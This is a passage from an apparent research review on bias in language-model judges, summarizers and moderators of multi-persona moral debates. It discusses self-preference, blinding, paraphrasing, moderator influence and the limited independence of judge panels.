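Comparing perplexities without rewriting the speeches would be less informative, because perplexity depends on content as well as wording. A model that would advise warning the partner will probably assign low perplexity to the sentence "the doctor should warn her". As a judge, it might prefer a speech containing that sentence because the wording is familiar, because the conclusion matches its own, or both.

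### Removing names

Blind judging means hiding the identity of the speaker, its persona or its base model from the judge. Removing model names is the easiest step, and Ansari and colleagues tested its effect on 200 of the medical questions. The average bias was 1.24 places without names and slightly lower, at 1.15, with them, so the names could not have caused most of the measured bias.

Other evidence on names is mixed. According to *UDA* (2025), Koo and colleagues found that showing models' real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in smaller ones. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put false names on plans for defending computer networks, so that ChatGPT's plan appeared as Claude's and Claude's as Gemini's. On average, a judge's score did not change when a plan carried the judge's own name.

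Labels had a clearer effect when they identified work as the judge's own or another model's. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whoever had made them, and all ten judges favoured that label.

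The researchers repeated this test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

These results are easier to reconcile if models don't always recognise their own names. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Terra" above an answer may not realise that it is GPT-5.6 Terra, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous. The studies did not test this explanation.

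A debate system can give the same cue without a label. Chat software usually marks a model's earlier replies as its own. If a model writes the care ethicist's speeches and then judges the debate in the same conversation, it may read those speeches as its own work. The designer can avoid this by starting a new conversation for the judge and pasting in all the speeches as ordinary text.

### Hiding personas and base models

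Persona names may influence a judge even when model names do not. The same argument could seem more or less authoritative under the heading "philosophy student" than under "social welfare student". Chae and colleagues describe earlier work in which judges ranked text labelled as an expert's highest, text labelled as an ordinary person's second, and text labelled as a model's last. A designer can replace the headings with letters, keeping each speaker's letter the same within a debate so that the judge can follow the replies, and shuffling the letters between debates.

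Hiding a speaker's persona means removing the headings and any phrases in the speeches that reveal it, such as "as a consequentialist" or "in my volunteer work". The arguments themselves are harder to hide. A speaker who says that the patient has not released the doctor from a promise is plainly giving a duty-based argument, and removing that sentence would remove the argument.

Researchers could test whether the headings matter by showing the judge the care ethicist's speeches under the heading "duty-based ethicist" in half of the trials and under the correct heading in the other half. If the verdict changes with the heading, the judge is responding to the persona's name. If it stays the same, the heading probably has little effect, although the judge might have noticed the mismatch and ignored the heading.

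Hiding which base model wrote a text is similarly difficult because style can reveal the author even without a name. In the medical study, the judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names. Stripping the formatting would remove some clues, but a model's word choice and way of building an argument would remain.

### Paraphrasing the speeches

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide authorship by changing the wording. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and each answer came with a short explanation. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. This made the judges less able to recognize their own answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

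For four judges the researchers added later, accuracy in those cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of the four were still right only about a third of the time. Thirty people who compared the original and altered explanations found no difference in quality. The altered wording also had less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, which suggests the change worked by hiding authorship.

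Mahbub and Feng had the judge's model paraphrase the whole competing explanation so that both would sound like the judge. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and the judge got better at identifying its own answer. With the difference in style gone, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with.

Style still affected the stronger judges. The three stronger models were more likely to accept the competitor's correct answer when the researchers paired it with an explanation written by the judge's own model. The weaker models more often accepted the competitor's explanation, even when it supported a wrong answer.

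Changing a few words may also help less than these results suggest, because many judges may have little self-preference on this reading task for a paraphrase to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to the task, two of three judges no longer showed any preference for their own wrong answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, kept a preference of 6.5 points.

In a moral debate, it makes sense to have a model that plays no other role paraphrase every speech. If the judge's model rewrote only one debater's speeches, that debater would sound more familiar to the judge. As with rewriting for length, someone has to check that the new version keeps every claim. Even an accurate paraphrase could give the judge's moral leaning more influence, if the judge favours the side it agrees with once the speeches no longer differ in style. The reading experiment suggests this risk but did not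 include moral questions.

### Hiding the debaters from one another

Debaters can also treat an answer differently because of who gave it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied groups of five copies of a model that answered factual and reasoning questions. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one from another copy, called a peer, then answered again. A majority vote decided the group's final answer, so there was no outside judge.

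The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. They measured conformity, which is how often a debater switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy, which is how often it kept its own. In their mathematical model, a debater holds a certain amount of belief in each possible answer, and each answer it reads adds to that amount. The gap between the two measures is:

conformity − obstinacy = (difference in belief + difference in weight) ÷ total belief after the update

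The difference in belief is the debater's earlier belief in the peer's answer minus its belief in its own. The difference in weight is how much the peer's statement adds minus how much the debater's own statement adds. Suppose a debater starts with 5 units of belief in its own answer and 3 in its peer's, then adds 1 unit for its own statement and 2 for the peer's, for a total of 11. The gap is (−2 + 1) ÷ 11, or about −9 percentage points. If both statements had a weight of 1.5, the gap would be about −18 points, so the extra weight on the peer's statement moved the gap about 9 points toward the peer.

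To make the weights equal, Choi and colleagues removed the labels that told debaters which answer was theirs. Because all the debaters were copies of one model, their differences in belief should cancel out over many disagreements, leaving a gap of about zero between how often they switch answers and how often they keep their own. On medical questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5 32B with labels switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own answer 48.8% of the time, a gap of 0.024.

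Authorship labels moved debaters toward their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. Deferring to others was therefore much more common among these debaters than favouring their own answers. Hiding the labels did not always bring the gap close to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, the gap changed from 0.151 to −0.157.

Debaters also kept correct answers more often in the unlabelled debates. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, they became 64.3% less likely to give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but also 14.9% less likely to replace a wrong answer with a peer's right one.

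Because the experiment hid the debaters' identities from one another, it can't show how an outside judge would behave without knowing who was speaking. Hiding authorship also fits poorly with assigned moral views, because the duty-based ethicist has to know which speech is its own to defend it. It could work later, for example when the three debaters vote on written proposals without knowing who suggested each one.

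### The judge's own view remains

Hiding authorship, even perfectly, would not remove the judge's moral leaning, because a judge can agree with an argument without knowing who made it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models judged debates on questions without an agreed answer, including moral ones, and mostly kept their initial positions whichever models were debating. In CHAL, the judge never saw the personas, yet changing the values in its prompt reversed which side usually won.

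*Arbiters of Ambivalence* describes its result as compatible with findings that models prefer their own outputs. But preferring one's own outputs can have different effects from agreeing with a position. A judge that leans toward disclosure will tend to favour that side whichever model argues for it, while a judge with self-preference will favour its own model's speeches on either side. Swapping which model argues for disclosure can separate the two effects.

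Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can remove self-preference completely without separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying to stop the judge from relying too heavily on those beliefs. On the reading questions, an answer key showed when a judge had relied on them too heavily. Without a key, a researcher who blinds the judge can check whether names or wording change the verdict, but not whether the judge has given its own moral view too much weight.

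## What changes when the model only moderates or summarizes?

A user who distrusts a judge's moral leaning can ask for a summary instead of a verdict, or have a moderator help the debaters reach their own conclusion. The model can still influence the result without a vote, because a summarizer controls what the user reads and a moderator controls much of what the debaters discuss.

### Two accurate summaries of one debate

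By the end of the confidentiality debate, the consequentialist would warn the partner now and the duty-based ethicist would keep silent. The care ethicist would help the patient tell her, and warn her only if he still refused. One summarizer might write:

> Two of the three debaters think the doctor should warn the partner, even against the patient's wishes. They disagree only on whether to give the patient a chance to tell her first. The third thinks the doctor should keep the patient's secret.

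Another might write:

> Two of the three debaters say the doctor should not warn the partner now. Both say the doctor should protect the patient's confidence and urge him to tell her himself, and they differ only on what to do if he refuses. The third says the doctor should break confidence and warn her immediately.

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but a doctor who read only the first would probably prepare to call the partner, and one who read only the second would probably wait. The care ethicist's proposal is conditional, so a summarizer can produce a majority for either of the other two positions by counting the proposal with it.

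The wording adds to the effect. "Keep his secret" makes silence sound like collusion, while "protect the patient's confidence" makes it sound like a professional duty. Both summaries also leave out the argument that patients who expect disclosure may avoid testing. Without that argument, the duty-based ethicist seems to be defending a rule for its own sake.

Checking the summaries against the transcript would not reveal any of this, because neither contains an error. A stricter prompt that asks for each debater's proposed action, its conditions and its main reason, and forbids counting supporters, would help more because it gives the summarizer less freedom to group the positions. Someone still has to choose the main reason and decide whose position comes first.

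### Do summaries leave out unusual opinions?

Experiments on summaries have mostly measured how well they cover what people said, which is easier to score than the conclusion a summary favours. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), eighteen models summarized 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, health insurance and tipping. The researchers also collected 4,500 ratings from other people, each of whom wrote an opinion and then judged a summary. They used most of these ratings to train a small model to score how well a summary represents a given opinion.

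The researchers then used a program to pick out opinions with unusual content. The summaries represented these opinions less well than the rest, by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the difference was about 0.001. The gap for unusual opinions appeared for all 18 models and ranged from 0.031 to 0.040. It is small but not trivial, since the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

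On the test's yes-or-no questions, the program looked for unusual opinions within each side, so it could select someone who held the majority view for a rare reason. One participant, for example, valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race. A fair summary of 300 opinions might give that reason little space.

The researchers also asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries were less representative of those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. This group overlapped very little with the one the program had selected. Many of those who said yes wrote hesitantly, which may have made their views easier to overlook.

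Even in a debate among only three personas, where no one's view gets lost among many others, a summarizer could leave out a rare argument. It would likely omit the duty-based ethicist's point about testing, because that point appeals to consequences, which is unusual for that persona.

The order of the opinions seems to have mattered little. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the test it reports showed no consistent pattern. Two models summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions and represented early and late ones about equally well. Order might matter more in a debate, because later speeches answer earlier ones and the last reply can look like the settled view.

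The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people, shows that a summary need not favour the majority. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many candidate statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank them. A program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the winning statement to the group. The participants critique it, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

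In the original experiments, with groups of up to five people, participants endorsed these statements more than statements by human mediators. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Perhaps people who disliked the first statement had more to criticize, so their views made up more of the material for the revised one.

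These results are compatible with the gap found with 18 general-purpose models, because the Habermas Machine worked with much smaller groups and its developers had trained it on people's rankings of group statements. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to its success, which suggests that a summarizer does better with an explicit rule for choosing among drafts than with a single draft.

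Proportional weight is also a questionable aim when the user has chosen the debaters. Adding a second consequentialist to the confidentiality debate would shift a proportional summary toward disclosure, even if the newcomer made no new argument.

### Steering while the debate is running

A moderator affects the transcript itself. If it asks, "What happens to the partner while the patient makes up his mind?", the next round will be about her risk of infection. If it asks, "What will other patients do when they hear about this case?", the next round will be about trust in doctors. Both questions are fair, but a later reader will find one concern discussed at length and the other barely mentioned.

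*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process interventions, such as managing turns and keeping time, from content interventions, in which a facilitator adds its own judgments or recommendations. The moderator's two questions show that this distinction can be hard to draw, because neither recommends anything but each draws attention to one consideration.

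Even the speaking order can affect the outcome. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found in *When Order Matters* that when models debated in turn, a debater had more influence on the final answer if it spoke first. A strong model that spoke after weaker ones lost much of its advantage. Giving it a less agreeable persona restored some of its influence and made the final answers more accurate. By contrast, speaking last usually helped in the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, where an outside judge gave the verdict. No order is neutral in every format, so it is safer to rotate the speaking order over several runs.

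Moderators may also decide when to end a debate. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to recognize when debaters are ready to settle on an answer. In one multiple-choice example, a debater began to argue that none of the options fitted perfectly and then chose C. The trained moderator ended the debate before this argument prevailed and returned the correct answer, B.

The confidentiality debate has no answer key, so there is no way to check whether the moderator stopped it at the right time. The moderator could stop when the consequentialist admits that a short delay might be acceptable, or continue until the care ethicist admits that any delay puts the partner at risk. Both admissions look like progress toward agreement, but they favour different conclusions.

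*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) provides direct evidence of a moderator's effect in a group made only of models. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, both with a contrarian persona, debated 100 topics from an online forum for five rounds. With a neutral moderator, their final positions ranged from close agreement to wide disagreement. When the moderator had a "Consensus Builder" persona, more debates ended in close agreement, but the debaters reported about the same confidence and mental effort as with the neutral moderator.

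Reza measured agreement by how similar the text of the final statements was. Opponents who use the same vocabulary can score high on this measure while disagreeing about what to do. Reza also didn't record which side gave way, so the experiment shows that a moderator can increase apparent agreement, but not that a moderator can steer debaters toward a particular view.

### Three experiments with human groups

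Experiments with people show in more detail what a facilitator changes. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes and covered three of nine charities. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

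The main comparison involved 225 groups. Each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, and one with a facilitator that looked for common problems such as premature agreement. The order was random, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played both facilitators. Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. Consensus had little room to rise, since the typical group scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

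The facilitators changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizing facilitator than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the other facilitator. Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they made 18 comparisons, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance even across that many.

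In the transcripts, the facilitators often restated the splits participants had proposed, including extreme ones, which may explain the result. Repeating an unusual number may have made it seem more legitimate or given the group a reference point to bargain from. The researchers did not test this directly, which they could have done by having a facilitator repeat only some proposals.

Participants noticed the facilitator's help more than its influence. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But with a facilitator, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal, and their average ratings for feeling heard were no higher. The summarizing facilitator wrote about 186 words per discussion, more than the three people combined.

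The other two experiments used hidden-profile tasks, in which each person has only part of the information and the group can find the best option only by combining it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each chose one of three job candidates. A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. GPT-5 could summarize, encourage quiet members or raise an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, but it didn't know which candidate was best.

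With either kind of facilitator, people sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, after adjusting for how much each group wrote. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. This happened even though the facilitator sometimes argued against an emerging agreement.

The decisions improved too. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups under each kind of facilitation, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator. Because a group counted as correct only if everyone chose the right candidate, some of this gain could come from greater unanimity rather than better individual judgment. But groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7, so they probably reasoned from better information.

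Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a similar task, choosing a city to host a sporting event. The facts each person saw made the second-best city look like the best. Some groups had no help, some saw a short message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted at least every 90 seconds, with instructions to hear from everyone and track pros and cons. It brought more information into the discussion, mainly because the least active members contributed more. Neither the human nor the model facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

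| Experiment | Participants | Change in the discussion | Change in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | 879 people in groups of three | Slightly fewer messages from people, no more evenly shared | No significant gain in consensus, but one charity's share fell by up to 5.5 points |
| Córdova and colleagues | 414 people in groups of three | Nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice | More unanimous votes, and correct group decisions rose from 33% to 57% |
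| Alsobay and colleagues | 1,475 people, in groups of five plus some human facilitators | More information shared | No significant effect on the choice |

The two hidden-profile experiments used different models, group sizes and styles of facilitation, so it is hard to say why only one of them improved decisions. Together with the charity experiment, they show that agreement, information and outcome can change separately, so a designer who checks only whether debaters agree more could miss a change in what they agree on.

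### What carries over to groups of models?

The gains in shared information probably don't carry over to an ordinary simulated debate. In the hidden-profile tasks, each person held facts the others couldn't know. Three personas running on one base model have the same background knowledge, so a moderator has no private facts to draw out. That changes if the user gives each debater a different document, such as the patient's medical record or the professional code of conduct.

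Restating proposals could well have the same effect in simulated debates. A moderator's recap becomes part of the text that every debater reads before it writes again. If the recap mentions a two-week deadline three times, the debaters may start to argue about whether two weeks is too long instead of whether there should be a deadline at all. Models may be even easier to sway than people, since the debaters that Choi and colleagues studied often switched from their own answers to a peer's. An instruction to defend a persona would make them harder to sway, and none of these experiments shows which influence is stronger.

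Parisi and colleagues rewarded groups for consensus, and Córdova and colleagues gave a bonus for a unanimous correct vote. The models in Reza's experiments had no such rewards, but some still converged. Across 362 topics with a neutral moderator, the final statements of two small Llama debaters were very similar after three rounds and slightly more similar after seven.

The charity experiment's design is easier to apply to other settings than its numerical results. A researcher can run the same dilemma many times with no moderator, with a neutral one and with the moderator under test, and count how often the debates in each condition end in disclosure. Using models makes these repeated debates inexpensive, and the same debaters can take part in every condition without learning from earlier rounds.

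### Asking the debaters to approve the draft

One remedy is to let the debaters correct the moderator's draft. In the *Narration-of-Thought* experiment described earlier, Cooper and Velásquez let debaters request changes before a final vote, which was nearly always unanimous.

Letting debaters request changes to the moderator's draft is the more valuable step. If a draft presented the care ethicist as simply in favour of disclosure, for example, that debater could ask the moderator to restore the condition attached to that support. On average, the revised drafts addressed 2.98 of the three debaters' requested changes.

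The final vote preserved a little information about disagreement. Only 4 of 246 votes went against the revised draft. All four came from the person most affected or the third party, in cases where a change that satisfied one debater harmed another's interests. For example, the senior colleague voted against the draft in a case about whistleblowing at a drug company.

Acceptance may be this high because the drafts were fair, or because the debaters accept almost any tidy compromise that mentions their concerns. Cooper and Velásquez used GPT-4o mini as the moderator and found no clear difference when they replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one moderator, but it fits both explanations. They did not test how the debaters would respond to a deliberately slanted draft.

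The odds model shows why that test matters. Suppose the moderator's draft might lean toward disclosure. The consequentialist would accept such a draft anyway, so only the duty-based ethicist's vote is informative. With invented numbers, if that debater accepts 95% of fair drafts and 30% of slanted ones, it is about 3.2 times as likely to accept a fair draft as a slanted one. If it instead accepts 90% of slanted drafts, the ratio is only 1.06, and its acceptance is almost worthless as evidence that the draft is fair.

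The second case is more likely when the debater runs on the moderator's base model. If that model leans toward disclosure, it may write a slanted draft without detecting the slant, and then miss it again when it votes as the duty-based ethicist. The persona's prompt will probably make the model reject a draft that plainly contradicts the ethicist's view, but the model may still overlook a softer verb, a missing reason or a condition moved to the end.

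When copies of a model all agree, their answer can be more biased. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that debating models quickly agreed on biased decisions in tasks such as recommending investments and comparing chatbot answers. The bias was strongest at low temperature, when the models' responses were most alike, and both the bias and the consensus weakened as the temperature was raised.

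Removing the central drafter does not solve this problem. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name, where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Any delegate can propose a group statement, and all of them rank the proposals. Opinions written from a delegate's stored notes about its user were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

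Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own view of the topic may be replacing the user's. Delegates that users hosted themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Running each debater on a different base model is still a sensible precaution, but it may not remove a leaning that many models share.

When every debater runs on the moderator's base model, their consent mainly shows that the draft does not openly contradict any persona's instructions, not that it is neutral. A designer can test the vote by planting faults in test drafts. One draft could omit the care ethicist's deadline, and another could describe silence as "abandoning the partner". If the debaters accept these drafts as readily as fair ones, their approval of the real draft is weak evidence that it is neutral.

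### Combining the positions before writing

Another approach uses a separate step to determine what the group thinks before a language model writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey et al., 2026) applied this to film reviews. A model recorded whether each review was positive or negative about aspects such as the plot and the performances. A program then found the combined set of opinions that disagreed least, in total, with the individual reviews, and a language model turned that set into prose.

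The same method can combine the positions in the confidentiality debate. Each debater's position becomes a list of yes-or-no answers, and the disagreement between two lists is the number of answers that differ.

| Claim | Consequentialist | Duty-based ethicist | Care ethicist | Combined position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge the patient to tell his partner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the partner now | Yes | No | No | No |
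| Warn her if he still refuses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The combined position matches the care ethicist's on every claim and differs from the consequentialist's and the duty-based ethicist's on one claim each, for a total of two differences. Every other set of answers has a higher total. The care ethicist therefore wins, although no model judged the arguments.

This way of counting takes the majority answer to each claim as the combined position, so the choice of claims can decide the result. If the list contained only "warn the partner now", the answer would be no, by two to one. If it contained only "warn her, against his wishes if necessary", the answer would be yes, also by two to one. These are the same two majorities as in the summaries at the start of this section. The arbiter still has influence when positions are combined first, but the user can check much of it in a short table.

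For weaker models, the method made a large difference. GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how clearly it preserved disagreements between reviewers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.18 when it merged the reviews directly and 6.42 when it wrote from the combined opinions. GPT-5 already did well without the extra step, and adding it to the same merging method lowered its score from 6.66 to 5.35. Film reviews also suit this approach better than moral debates do, because nearly every review covers the same few aspects. In a moral debate, participants often also disagree about which claims belong on the list.

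### Quoting the debaters instead of rewriting them

An arbiter that selects original statements can't soften their wording or merge two positions, but it still chooses whom to quote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for making that choice. Its main data came from online discussions about the right to protest, in which roughly 100 to 300 Americans answered each question. Participants voted on some of one another's statements, and a model predicted the missing votes.

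The simplest rule selects the statements with the most approval. A bridging rule selects statements with high approval even in the political group that likes them least. A diversity rule selects statements so that every opinion is as close as possible to at least one of them. Proportional rules guarantee some representation to groups that are large enough. For example, if 30 people took part and the report has room for three statements, then whenever ten people approve of the same statement, at least one of those ten must approve of a selected statement.

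No rule for choosing statements did best on every measure. On controversial questions, choosing the most popular statements left about as many people, or more, without a statement they approved of as choosing at random did. A rule that combined proportionality with diversity usually represented the most people when there was room for only two or three statements. The bridging rule found the statements with the broadest support across political groups, but it left more people unrepresented than the proportional rules did. Choosing the rule is therefore another way to steer the outcome, though the designer can set the rule before the debate and publish it.

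A debate among three personas hardly needs such a rule, because the system can print each debater's final statement in full, in random order, and let the user compare them. Selecting excerpts becomes more useful when there are 30 personas or the speeches are too long to print, but shortening the speeches brings back some of the risk of rewriting them. For example, a program can confirm that "the doctor should warn her" appears in the care ethicist's speech and still leave out the condition "if he refuses".

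## Does a panel of judges correct the leanings of one?

If one judge leans toward disclosure in the confidentiality debate, a natural remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90% of the time.

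By the same arithmetic, a panel can be less accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right 10% of the time. Voting cancels out mistakes in different directions but strengthens a leaning that most of the judges share.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different developers. They compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows how well their decisions agreed with people's, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

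| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost less than a seventh as much. Its advantage over its own best member was much smaller, and on HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4 was also a weaker baseline than it could have been, since a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

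In the same study, on questions that took several steps to answer, each model's answers got the most generous marks when that model was the judge. Pooling the three judges' votes diluted this self-preference because each judge favoured a different model. If all three had favoured the same side, pooling would have left the bias in place.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far model judges fall short of Condorcet's assumption of independence. The effective number of votes is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

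effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, one judge's mistake on an item does not help predict whether another judge also gets it wrong, and the panel is worth all k votes. If φ is 1, the judges always err on the same items, and the panel is worth one vote.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6 votes, as the panel grows,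 and the first five judges already supplied 1.96.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. In Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors were right about 94% of the time. The actual judges all agreed on 319 of the pairs. Those unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for split verdicts, but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

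Common ways of making a panel more varied had little effect. Two judges from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than two from different developers, and the pair with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. When the judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more alike and the panel fell to 1.94 effective votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges made independent errors.

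Later studies found the same problem with other judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same kind of task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared pairs of chatbot answers using ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges amounted to 3.51 effective votes.

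A higher effective number does not make a better panel, as Hossain and colleagues' results for different panels on the same 400 comparisons show.

| Panel | Number of judges | Effective votes | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

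The three leading models made few mistakes but tended to make them on the same items, although they came from three developers. The small models erred more often and more haphazardly, which raises the effective number without making the verdicts better. (The 60.3% also counts ties as wrong, and the ten judges tied on 13% of the comparisons.)

In a second collection, the task was to pick the safer of two answers, which is closer to moral judgment than most of the tasks in this research. The three leading models averaged only 71% accuracy, and their errors were still strongly correlated, at 0.60. The mixed panel had the most accurate majority, at 71.3%.

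The effective number of votes can also make a panel seem more reliable than it is. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges with the same weakness were wrong together. The votes then looked less correlated, and the panel's estimated number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority was wrong more often.

Correlated votes also distort significance tests. If ten judges each rule on 100 moral dilemmas, the analysis should count 100 observations, one per dilemma, rather than 1,000. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating each vote as a separate observation made a difference look statistically significant in 28% of samples where a test with one observation per item found no significant difference.

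### When does a panel beat its best judge?

Verga and colleagues recommended panels, but Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Kohli reconciles the two by saying that Verga and colleagues compared a panel with its average member. A panel easily beats its average member because individual quirks cancel out, but it can lose to its best member, whose good judgment gets no more weight than anyone else's.

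This account is only partly right. In the individual scores that Verga and colleagues reported, the panel beat its best member on two of the three sets of questions. It also did better at ranking chatbots, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for the best members. But these judges were about equally good, so there was no much better judge for the others to outvote. On one of Kohli's other collections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the panel only 77.7%.

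*Reasoning Jury* (2026) supports this explanation. Its panel of five leading models checked other models' reasoning, and GPT-5.4 was far better at this than the rest. The full panel's verdicts mostly followed GPT-5.4's. Without GPT-5.4, the other four together scored 8 points higher than the best of them alone and came within 3 points of the full panel.

In other studies, a panel's advantage over a single judge depended on how much the judges' errors differed. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from several developers chose among proposed solutions to reasoning problems, and their consensus beat a single-model judge on all seven benchmarks. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels barely beat the best single judge (89.61% accuracy against 89.55%) because the strongest judges shared most of their errors.

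A user who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer a panel, since it protects against picking a bad one. Agreement among the panel's members is a weaker reason to use it. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had several leading models score debates, which is the closest of these tasks to judging a moral debate. The judges agreed strongly, partly because some belonged to the same model family. Estimates of their accuracy based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

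### Should the judges discuss the case?

The judges in these studies mostly voted separately, but a designer could let them discuss the debate before ruling, as a jury does. Carro and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2026 study, using the same factual claims and assigned beliefs as in their tests of single judges. In the basic version, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and voted. Some panels then discussed it for three rounds.

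In half of the panels, two judges had a true belief and one had a false belief. In the other half, the reverse was true, so an overall accuracy near 50% reflects this even split rather than random guessing. When the judges had to reach a consensus, discussion cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels with a true-belief majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. These figures imply that panels with a false-belief majority were right about 5% of the time before discussion and about 6% after it.

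The two kinds of panel differed in the belief of just one of the three judges, yet this changed the result from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Discussion hardly altered that. The prompts told these judges to hold their beliefs, so changing one judge would probably have less effect if the judges had only a mild leaning.

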